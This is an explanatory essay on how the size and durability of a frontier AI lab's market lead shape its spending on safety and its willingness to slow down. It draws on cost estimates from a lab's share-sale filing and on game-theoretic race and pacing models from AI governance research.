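# How the Durability of a Frontier AI Lab's Lead Affects Its Spending on Safety and Its Ability to Slow Down

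## What a moat is, what restraint costs, and how the two are linked

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. These companies sell access to their models and decide how long to test a model before release, how many people to assign to safety research, and whether to slow down when something looks dangerous. AI governance researchers disagree about whether a lab with a secure market position takes more care over these decisions than a lab with rivals close behind. The answer matters for policy because governments can push an industry towards a few protected firms or many competing ones.

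Restraint is any choice to give up speed or revenue for safety. Labs have some selfish reasons for it, since an accident can drive away customers and bring lawsuits. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither own the lab nor buy from it. Economists call this an externality, an effect on others that a firm leaves out of its calculations. A lab that pays for only part of the damage its models do will therefore test them less than the public would want.

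### Moats and commoditization

A moat is anything that stops rivals from competing away a firm's lead or profits. Without one, a firm faces commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and price falls towards cost. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that frontier models are unusually exposed to commoditization. They start from the Bertrand paradox. If two firms sell the same product and compete only on price, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until price equals the cost of making one more unit.

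Real markets usually escape the paradox because products differ or because switching is inconvenient for customers. Narayanan and Kapur think sellers of raw model output have little such protection. At least three labs have stayed at the frontier with similar models and similar costs, hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see how similar the models are, and routing software lets customers change supplier easily. Thin margins would make the industry's investment hard to recover. To earn back $4–8 trillion over five years at a net margin of 5%, AI companies would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

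Instead, Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to build moats mostly in the products around the model. An assistant that holds a company's documents, memory and working routines is hard to replace even if its model is ordinary. Multi-year contracts and bundling also keep customers from leaving, and bundling favours Google and Microsoft because they already sell office software. Users also grow attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o after users protested against its withdrawal. None of these moats requires a better model than competitors have. Narayanan and Kapur think it unlikely that one lab will pull permanently ahead on technology, but others in the field take that possibility seriously, and much of the argument about racing depends on it.

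### Four quantities that can move apart

People often use "moat" to mean four different things. The *lead* is how far a lab is ahead of the next one, usually measured in months. *Durability* is how long observers expect a lead or a margin to last. The *margin* is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The *prize* is the extra value a lab expects from finishing first rather than second.

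Suppose Lab A has a model six months better than anyone else's. Most customers are content with the quality they can get elsewhere for less, so Lab A sells at a discount and loses ten cents on every dollar of sales. Lab B's model is no better than three others, but its software runs the accounts of several thousand companies that would need a year to switch, and it keeps forty cents of every dollar. Lab B's margin may also last longer than Lab A's lead, since a follower (a lab behind the leader that can copy or catch up) could match Lab A's model within months.

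The prize is separate from the other three. If the first lab to automate AI research stays ahead for a decade, Lab A stands to win an enormous prize even though it is losing money. If every breakthrough leaks within weeks, the prize is small for both labs. A forecast about restraint therefore has to specify which of the four it depends on. For example, "labs with moats can afford to be careful" is a claim about margins, so it could be true of Lab B and false of Lab A.

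### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

The top labs are close together. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's best model 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, one point more than Opus 5.5, which had led Google's best model by eight points in October.

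Other tests rank the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it poor at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found much the same split in the previous generation, where OpenAI's model beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but lost to it on software by 164 to 167. Even within the October index, six models came first on at least one test, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

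Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Open-weight models limit a lab's margins because the lab can charge little extra for work that a downloadable model does equally well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the lead, since labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

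Several other groups have measured the gap using different data. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks it across many benchmarks and lists an average of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate for cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of hacking skills in short exercises and in long simulated attacks on a company network. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a fit to data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and a LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

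| Comparison | Open-weight gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | Raschka |
| General capability, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed, September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, short exercises, mid-2026 | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | AISI |
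| Cybersecurity, long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) | AISI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The size of the gap therefore varies by a factor of about three, depending on the measure. A good part of that variation seems to come from whether the test questions are secret, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October to put most of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. But the new index also has harder science tasks, on which open models did especially badly, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase.

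It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. AISI found the cybersecurity gap narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's general average widened slightly. For a lab deciding how long it can safely hold something back, the useful figure is the gap in the skill that worries it. AISI treats the cybersecurity gap this way, as time for defenders to prepare.

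### What restraint costs

Figures from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public can be used to estimate roughly what each form of restraint might cost a lab of its size. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spending of $5.6 billion on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Unlike the margin defined above, this one also subtracts research and other running costs.

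Safety staff are the cheapest item. Three hundred researchers at an assumed $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, under half a percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Computing power for their experiments costs more. A tenth of the computing bill for the second quarter would be $560 million, about a third of Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of the year. Neither item directly delays the lab, except to the extent that the chips used for experiments would have trained the next model sooner.

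Most of the cost of longer testing comes from delayed sales. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's average monthly revenue rose from about $3.9 billion to $5.6 billion, or nearly $0.6 billion a month. If an extra month of testing delayed all of that growth by a month, the lab would take in about $0.6 billion less each month until it caught up. Over a quarter, with costs fixed, that would wipe out almost all of its adjusted profit. This estimate overstates the loss by including growth from models already on sale, but it leaves out later sales lost if customers leave during the wait and don't come back. An extra month of testing also shortens the lab's lead in released models by a month, though it shortens the internal lead by less if the lab keeps training its next model in the meantime.

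A lab that releases a model only to a few vetted customers gives up most of the model's revenue for as long as the limit lasts. It can still use the model itself and train a successor, so its development need not slow. But the limit stops being useful once similar capabilities are widely available elsewhere. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to cyber defenders in April 2026. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight Chinese model could also build complete software attacks on its own.

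Delaying training is more expensive, because the lab has already committed to paying for the chips. The computing bill is about $1.9 billion a month at the second-quarter rate, and Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its $630 billion in infrastructure contracts. The lab could recover some of the value by using the idle capacity to serve customers or do safety research. But each month of delay would still shorten its lead by a month, or by more if current models speed up work on their successors.

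During a full pause, the lab still pays the same fixed costs, and it also begins to lose existing revenue as rivals overtake it. A three-month pause would erase its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro if open-weight developers kept their pace, and closed rivals would catch up much sooner. The ranking is approximate because duration also matters. A two-week pause costs less than a year of limited release.

All these losses in months depend on rivals carrying on. If a common rule binds every lab at once, a three-month delay leaves each lab where it stood relative to the others. This is why the labs' talk of pacing since September 2026 has mostly been about doing it together. Pacing means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work keeps up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official,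 describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit it.

### How market position could change the decision

One line of algebra brings the pieces together. A month of extra testing is worth it to the lab itself when

q × (F + L) > C + d × V

q is how much the testing lowers the chance of a ruinous accident. F is the lab's franchise value, the present value of the future profits it would lose if it failed or a government shut it down. L is what it would owe in damages and fines. On the other side, C is the month's cost in money, d is the drop in the lab's chance of finishing first, and V is the prize.

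There are three arguments that a lasting lead encourages restraint. High margins give the lab spare money to cover C. Secure future profits raise F, so the lab has more to lose. With a long lead, a month's delay hardly changes the lab's chance of winning, so d is small. There are also two arguments that a lasting lead discourages restraint. If leads last, finishing first is worth more, which raises V for every lab still in contention. A dominant lab may also escape outside checks from customers who could leave or governments that could punish it, which lowers L.

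In an invented example, a leading lab has $200 billion of future profits and is competing for a $50 billion prize. A month-long test costs $0.6 billion and cuts the lab's chance of ruin by one percentage point and its chance of winning the prize by two. Ignoring damages, the test is worth $2 billion to the lab (1% of $200 billion) and costs it $1.6 billion ($0.6 billion plus 2% of $50 billion), so the lab runs it. If a rival closes in and the same month's delay cuts the chance of winning by five points, the cost rises to $3.1 billion and the lab skips the test.

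A more durable moat makes the leading lab more careful and its challengers more reckless. If we return to the two-point figure and make market positions twice as durable, future profits and the prize both double. The leader's case for testing gets stronger, with a benefit of $4 billion against a cost of $2.6 billion. For a challenger that started with only $20 billion of future profits, the test was already a bad bargain, with a benefit of $0.2 billion against a cost of $1.6 billion. It now becomes a worse one, with a benefit of $0.4 billion against a cost of $2.6 billion.

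Harm to outsiders enters the formula only through L. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, the test is worth a further $10 billion to society, but the challenger still skips it.

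## Race models: how the size of a lead changes spending on safety

How much safety a lab gives up to stay ahead depends partly on how its rivals respond, and researchers use game theory to study this. In a race model, several teams each decide how careful to be, knowing that the others face the same decision. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest race models, which are one-shot, each team chooses once and one team wins.

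### Safety as the lead divided by the prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work extends. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its project avoids a disaster that would ruin every team. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

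A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the prize for beating the rival, as a share of the value of winning, because a team's own safe win is worth e more to it than a rival's.

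Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − D to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up will overtake if

s − D > (1 − e) × s

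which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. So do Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, who also work out that the runner-up's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. Below the cap, that choice brings the two scores level, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

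With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4, because the runner-up is more willing to accept second place. At that enmity, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

D is on the same scale as safety, so one unit of D is the speed a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete ones. Suppose, for illustration, that complete precautions would delay a lab by a year. A three-month lead, roughly the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight one, is then a D of 0.25. The lab would take a quarter of the possible precautions at e = 1, half at e = 0.5, and all of them at e = 0.25 or less. If complete precautions took three years, the lab would take only a twelfth of them with the same lead at e = 1.

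Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shorten the expected lead. When capabilities fall at random within a fixed range, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth of it with five. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

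| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows exactly how much caution would reduce its chance of winning. Neither pattern always holds, though. If teams know only their own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

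### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the competitor with the higher score always wins, while in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also plays a part. Their competitors are two states racing for a military technology, but the mathematics applies equally to firms. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how strongly a difference in score affects the chance of winning. If one of two evenly matched competitors cuts its safety level by 0.1 to go faster, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% at m = 1 and to 73% at m = 10, and at m = 100 it is almost certain to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more.

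Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on race models with Trager, describes competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it puts in more effort and everyone else's effort stays fixed. The pressure is low if chance decides the winner, or if one side is so far ahead or behind that more effort makes no difference. It is high when the competitors are close and effort reliably improves performance.

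In the model with luck, a lead flattens the slope much more at m = 10 than at m = 1. At m = 10, a lab level with its rival adds 2.5 percentage points to its chance of winning for every 0.01 of safety it gives up. With a lead of 0.5 it adds only 0.07 points, so it has little reason to hurry. At m = 1, the same lead reduces the gain only from 0.25 points to 0.24. A longer lead therefore makes a lab more careful only if the race is fairly decisive. In the inequality from the previous section, the slope determines d, the drop in the lab's chance of finishing first.

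Even then, a lead relieves only part of the pressure to move fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into discounting, the hazard externality and the contest itself. Discounting means that a lab values profits more the sooner they arrive, even if it has no rivals.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between frontier labs is. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race becomes more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clear, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it put speed first. Progress in AI is also predictable to some extent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and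 Trager, 2023) cites experiments in which a model's performance rises with computing power along a regular curve. But no one can tell from the curve which lab will find the next big improvement in method, so luck probably still matters a good deal.

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustrative example, openness makes the race safer if m is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. They apply the theory to Cold War examples. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed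 a close race and pushed the United States to speed up its delayed satellite project. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, and they are better evidence of hurry than of lower safety.

Frontier labs are close in capability, and they largely know it from public rankings, although each lab can still hide what it has not released. Being close and knowing it is the dangerous combination if the race is decisive.

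A wide gap can also be dangerous if the laggard is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by the same three researchers found that risk rises with the gap when the rivals are very hostile. The D/e formula does not capture this danger because the runner-up in that model cannot deploy anything.

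### How many labs, and how much money each has

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same industry-wide resources are spread over more firms, more of them go to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

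The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets smaller than this, but in larger markets they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer just as much from a catastrophe as one that races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm. The chance of catastrophe is 40%, so building AGI has an expected value of −2 even for the winner (60% of 10, minus 40% of 20). If three rivals are certain to build AGI anyway, a fourth firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −8. If it enters with a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected payoff is −6.5, so it enters, although all four firms would prefer that nobody built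 AGI.

The expected loss of 8 is on both sides of the firm's comparison, so it cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also relies on a cancellation to conclude that a greater risk of catastrophe does not stop the race. But the loss cancels completely only if the firm's entry leaves the risk unchanged. If the fourth firm's entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 50%, its expected payoff would be −8.75, and it would do better to stay out. The "someone else will build it anyway" argument is therefore weakest for a leading lab, whose decisions probably affect the overall danger most.

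Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but they lower the chance that it ends in catastrophe only when the number of firms is below the critical size, and raise that chance when it is above. One plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain from AGI spends part of the extra resources protecting that gain, while a firm that expects to lose either way spends them on trying to finish first. Limits on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a market with few firms. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The critical size presumably depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, so it is hard to tell whether today's market of three leading labs and their followers is above or below it.

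Other models differ on whether more rivals increase the danger. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. Perhaps each player has less to gain from pushing further when it has a smaller chance of the prize. The most reckless player also determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so how reckless the competitors are may matter more than how many there are.

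### Helping the leader or the laggard

A government that offers cheap computing power to challengers narrows the leader's lead, and one that backs a national champion widens it. Jensen and colleagues model both policies. In their model, teams buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a team's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The outcome depends heavily on a parameter, θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to secure as it gets more capable. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster for the same safety spending. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect those odds, and if θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

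In one set of calculations, the leader is twice as productive as the laggard, and the government halves the price of computing power for one of them. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, helping the leader is safer whenever θ, which reflects how steep the trade-off is, is above −1. Helping the laggard would narrow the gap, and both would cut safety to get ahead. If any team's system can cause a disaster, helping the leader is still safer than helping the laggard when θ is high. When θ is low, helping the laggard is safer, because a subsidy to the leader would force the laggard to cut corners to keep up. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is safest.

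A very large subsidy, by contrast, can make one team's computing power so cheap that its rivals effectively cannot compete, and the risk of disaster then falls towards zero. But this result assumes that performance has no value except for winning. A lab that earns more from a better model would still have some reason to hurry, even without rivals.

Jensen and colleagues give only qualified support to the argument that the most careful lab should lead. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping a lab that thinks safety is very hard to achieve is better than helping one that thinks it is trivial. When the labs' beliefs differ only slightly, helping the more careful one often reduces safety. If the labs differ instead in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to help the less careful one, since it responds more to pressure and relaxes more once it is ahead. These patterns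 come from solving the model by computer at many chosen parameter values and have not been proven mathematically.

### How far the assumptions hold

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that *Racing to the Precipice* treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. That would be true of human extinction, or of an accident that led governments to ban the technology, but many accidents would mainly hurt the lab responsible. Suppose the leader's failure leaves the runner-up with half the value of a safe win, because the leader's customers switch to the runner-up. The runner-up then overtakes only if s is above (D + 0.5)/(e + 0.5). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.47, because the runner-up would rather wait for the leader to fail than gamble on a rushed system of its own. So the original model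 overstates the pressure to cut safety when the risk is an ordinary commercial accident, such as a data leak, and fits best when the harm is so large that no lab escapes it.

A more worrying simplification is that the losers do no harm. Labs that come second also release models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, both sides take fewer precautions because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Safety falls to 55% of its previous level when the two sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own capability. A lead protects the public less when losers can also do harm, because the leader can be careful only with its own models.

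The high chances of disaster also depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries deciding whether to race or pause, assumes that a racing country still has a safety level of 0.85. If the D/e model uses that level as its minimum, a lead of 0.2 produces a 12% chance of disaster instead of 80%. However, lower enmity no longer helps much. The result is the same at e = 0.5, because dropping every precaution now reduces the runner-up's safety by at most 15 percentage points, and it will accept that reduction to win. The leader still spends its whole lead on precautions and no more.

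These models also simplify by assuming that labs trade speed for safety at a fixed rate. Some precautions take almost no time. For example, safety researchers cost a large lab so little that a short lead is a poor reason not to hire them. Other precautions improve the product, and customers pay for them. Dafoe suggests that "safety" in these models should mean only the safety work that does not also help a lab win the race. Under that definition the trade-off is real, but it applies to a smaller share of safety spending, mostly delays, longer tests and limits on release.

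The assumption of a single finish line probably does the most to produce the bleak results. A 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, blames the sudden jump between losing and winning. If the slightly faster team takes everything, a tiny sacrifice of safety can gain a large reward. Once luck smooths the jump, a lab should move resources from safety to speed only if

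(relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

For example, a lab might have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its system would be safe. Moving some researchers to capabilities would raise its chance of winning to 55% and lower its chance of a safe outcome to 76%. These are relative changes of 10% and 5%, so the left side is 0.5. If the rival is equally careful and the lab values the rival's success 70% as much as its own, the right side is 0.3, and the lab should not move the researchers. If the rival is only half as careful, the right side is 0.65, and the lab should move them.

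A careless rival does not always justify racing, however. The post considers a lab that can gradually lower its safety to a reckless rival's level, raising its chance of winning to 50% as it does so. After a reader corrected the algebra, the result was that a lab that cares only about how safe the winner is should start cutting safety only if its chance of winning is below 25%, no matter how reckless the rival is.

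Another reader argued that second place is often worth a lot, which would weaken the pressure further. This fits the present market, where several labs sell similar models at the same time. But these labs also face constant pressure to release new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A third reader of the LessWrong post proposed treating the race as hundreds of rounds, in each of which a lab earns money and power in proportion to what it has invested in capabilities. The post's author agreed that this case was important. In such a race, a lab could cut safety spending to fund its next model even if it never expected to win outright.

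## Slowing down with a lead: models and experiments that run over time

In a race that lasts for years, a lab can slow down, let its rivals close in and then speed up again. One-shot models leave this out. When labs can keep changing speed, a lead also gives a lab time to slow down. A lab that is six months ahead can give up six months of development before any rival catches up.

That time is useful if safety research makes progress during it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research widens the range of capabilities that people can handle safely, while other AI research pushes the capability frontier outwards. If the frontier stops moving, the safe range can catch up. Slowing down also gives researchers more time to use each generation of models for safety work. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long before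 the next generation arrives.

### How long a pause can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a game between two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the distance above the threshold grows. The danger comes from existing capabilities, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

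Most of the analysis compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, the follower races and the leader may race too, but only up to a chosen distance above safety. The leader then stops until either safety or the follower catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader advances with it at speed g. Once the firms are level, if they are not too far above safety, they both wait for it to catch up and then keep pace with it.

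Suppose a lab developing at full speed gains one unit of capability a month, and safety rises half as fast. The leader starts six units ahead of the follower and two units above the safety threshold.

| Month | Leader | Safety threshold | Follower | What the leader does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Stops |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | Develops at half speed |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Develops at half speed, as does the follower |

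The leader stops completely for four months, the time the safety threshold takes to rise two units at half a unit a month. The follower then needs another four months to close the remaining gap, because the leader is moving again. In total, the leader gives up six months of development, its whole lead. If it had raced, it would have reached 14 by month 8, six units above the safety threshold.

If the threshold had started at 2 instead of 4, the follower would have arrived first, after six months. The two firms would then have had to wait together for two more months. A lead of six units therefore lets the leader stop alone for at most six months, and any longer stop needs the follower's cooperation.

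### When slowing down pays

Whether the leader wants to spend its lead this way depends on profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. In an invented example, a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60% (α = 0.6) and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40% (β = 0.4). If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep pace with a safety threshold that rises half as fast, their profits grow by 10%. Pacing together costs each firm 10 points of growth, so it pays if it removes a risk of disaster of more than 10% a year.

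A firm loses more if it slows down alone. The rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not it slows down, so by halving its own speed the firm loses half of the 60%. A leader that expects its rival to race forever will slow down only if the risk is above 30% a year.

The general cutoffs follow the same reasoning and use the effective hazard, h. This is the constant risk that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risk, which may rise over time.

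| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| h < (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 10% to 30% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| h > (1 − g)α | Above 30% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

Firms cannot sustain pacing if the risk is smaller than the growth they would give up by slowing down together. They cannot sustain universal racing if the risk is larger than the growth one firm would give up by slowing down alone. Between these cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

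In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, the leader is on the safety threshold and slightly ahead. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current profit rate. If it slows down to stay on the threshold and the follower keeps racing after catching up, they are worth 0.340 times that rate. If the follower also slows down after catching up, the paper's formula gives about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore the leader's best choice only if it expects the follower to do the same.

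The lower cutoff can be worryingly high. In the invented example, both firms would race at a risk of 9% a year, even though a disaster would be more likely than not within eight years. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety rises at 80% of full development speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%. A risk of 15% a year, which was compatible with either racing or pacing, is now too high for universal racing to be an equilibrium. But this result depends on the risk jumping as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the risk rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to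 1, because development then pulls ahead of safety only slowly and racing stays fairly safe for a long time.

A firm that heavily discounts future profits has more reason to race when risk grows with distance above safety, because the worst dangers come late in the race and it gives them little weight. If the risk is the same at every distance above safety, discounting does not affect the cutoffs. A lab that doubts it will survive to earn later profits discounts them heavily, so commoditization could push it towards racing even if its technical position stayed the same.

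Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. In the invented example with a constant risk of 15% a year and a discount rate of 25%, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety only if their development is less than about eight months ahead of it. If they are further ahead, waiting would take so long that they would rather race permanently. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to keep if it comes early.

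Cooperation between the firms is not always safe either. When firms can base their choices on the whole history of the race, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing than by both keeping to the threshold. Each firm waits while the other builds a profitable lead, and both accept some risk of disaster.

### A longer lead can make a pause less attractive

In the one-shot formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader becomes safer as its lead grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a longer lead either makes the leader less safe or has no effect. For a given distance above safety, a longer lead never makes a leader pause when it would otherwise race.

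The table uses an invented example to show how large the effect can be. The leader is again two months of development above safety, with a risk of 15% a year and a discount rate of 25%. Each value is the worth of the leader's future profits as a multiple of its current annual profit.

| Leader's position | Value if it pauses now | Value if it races |
|---|---|---|
| 6-month lead | 5.08 | 5.00 |
| 12-month lead | 4.31 | 5.00 |
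| 12-month lead, with α and β halved | 3.95 | 3.33 |

The leader narrowly prefers to pause with a six-month lead but keeps racing with a 12-month lead, and its choice changes at about six and a half months. A leader that pauses has to let the follower close the whole lead before the two can settle into pacing together. A longer lead makes pausing less attractive because the lead is worth more to keep and the follower takes longer to close it.

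The two kinds of model give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the value of a lead. In the one-shot race, the leader gains nothing from being further ahead than necessary, so it may as well spend the surplus on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every extra month of lead continues to raise profits.

The last row of the table halves α and β, which describes a lab whose customers care half as much about model quality, perhaps because switching would disrupt their work. Such a lab loses less when a follower catches up, and it pauses even with a 12-month lead. A lab may therefore be more willing to pause if its moat comes from products and contracts than if it comes from having the best model.

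Diminishing returns to a lead could also make the leader cautious again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a simpler race in which a firm that stops can never restart and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier further. In their main example, each firm's profit is its share of a fixed prize. A firm with half the prize has much more left to take than a firm with 90% of it, so a small advance raises its profit by a percentage five times as large. If the rival has already stopped, the firm with 90% will therefore stop at a fifth of the risk that the firm with half would accept.

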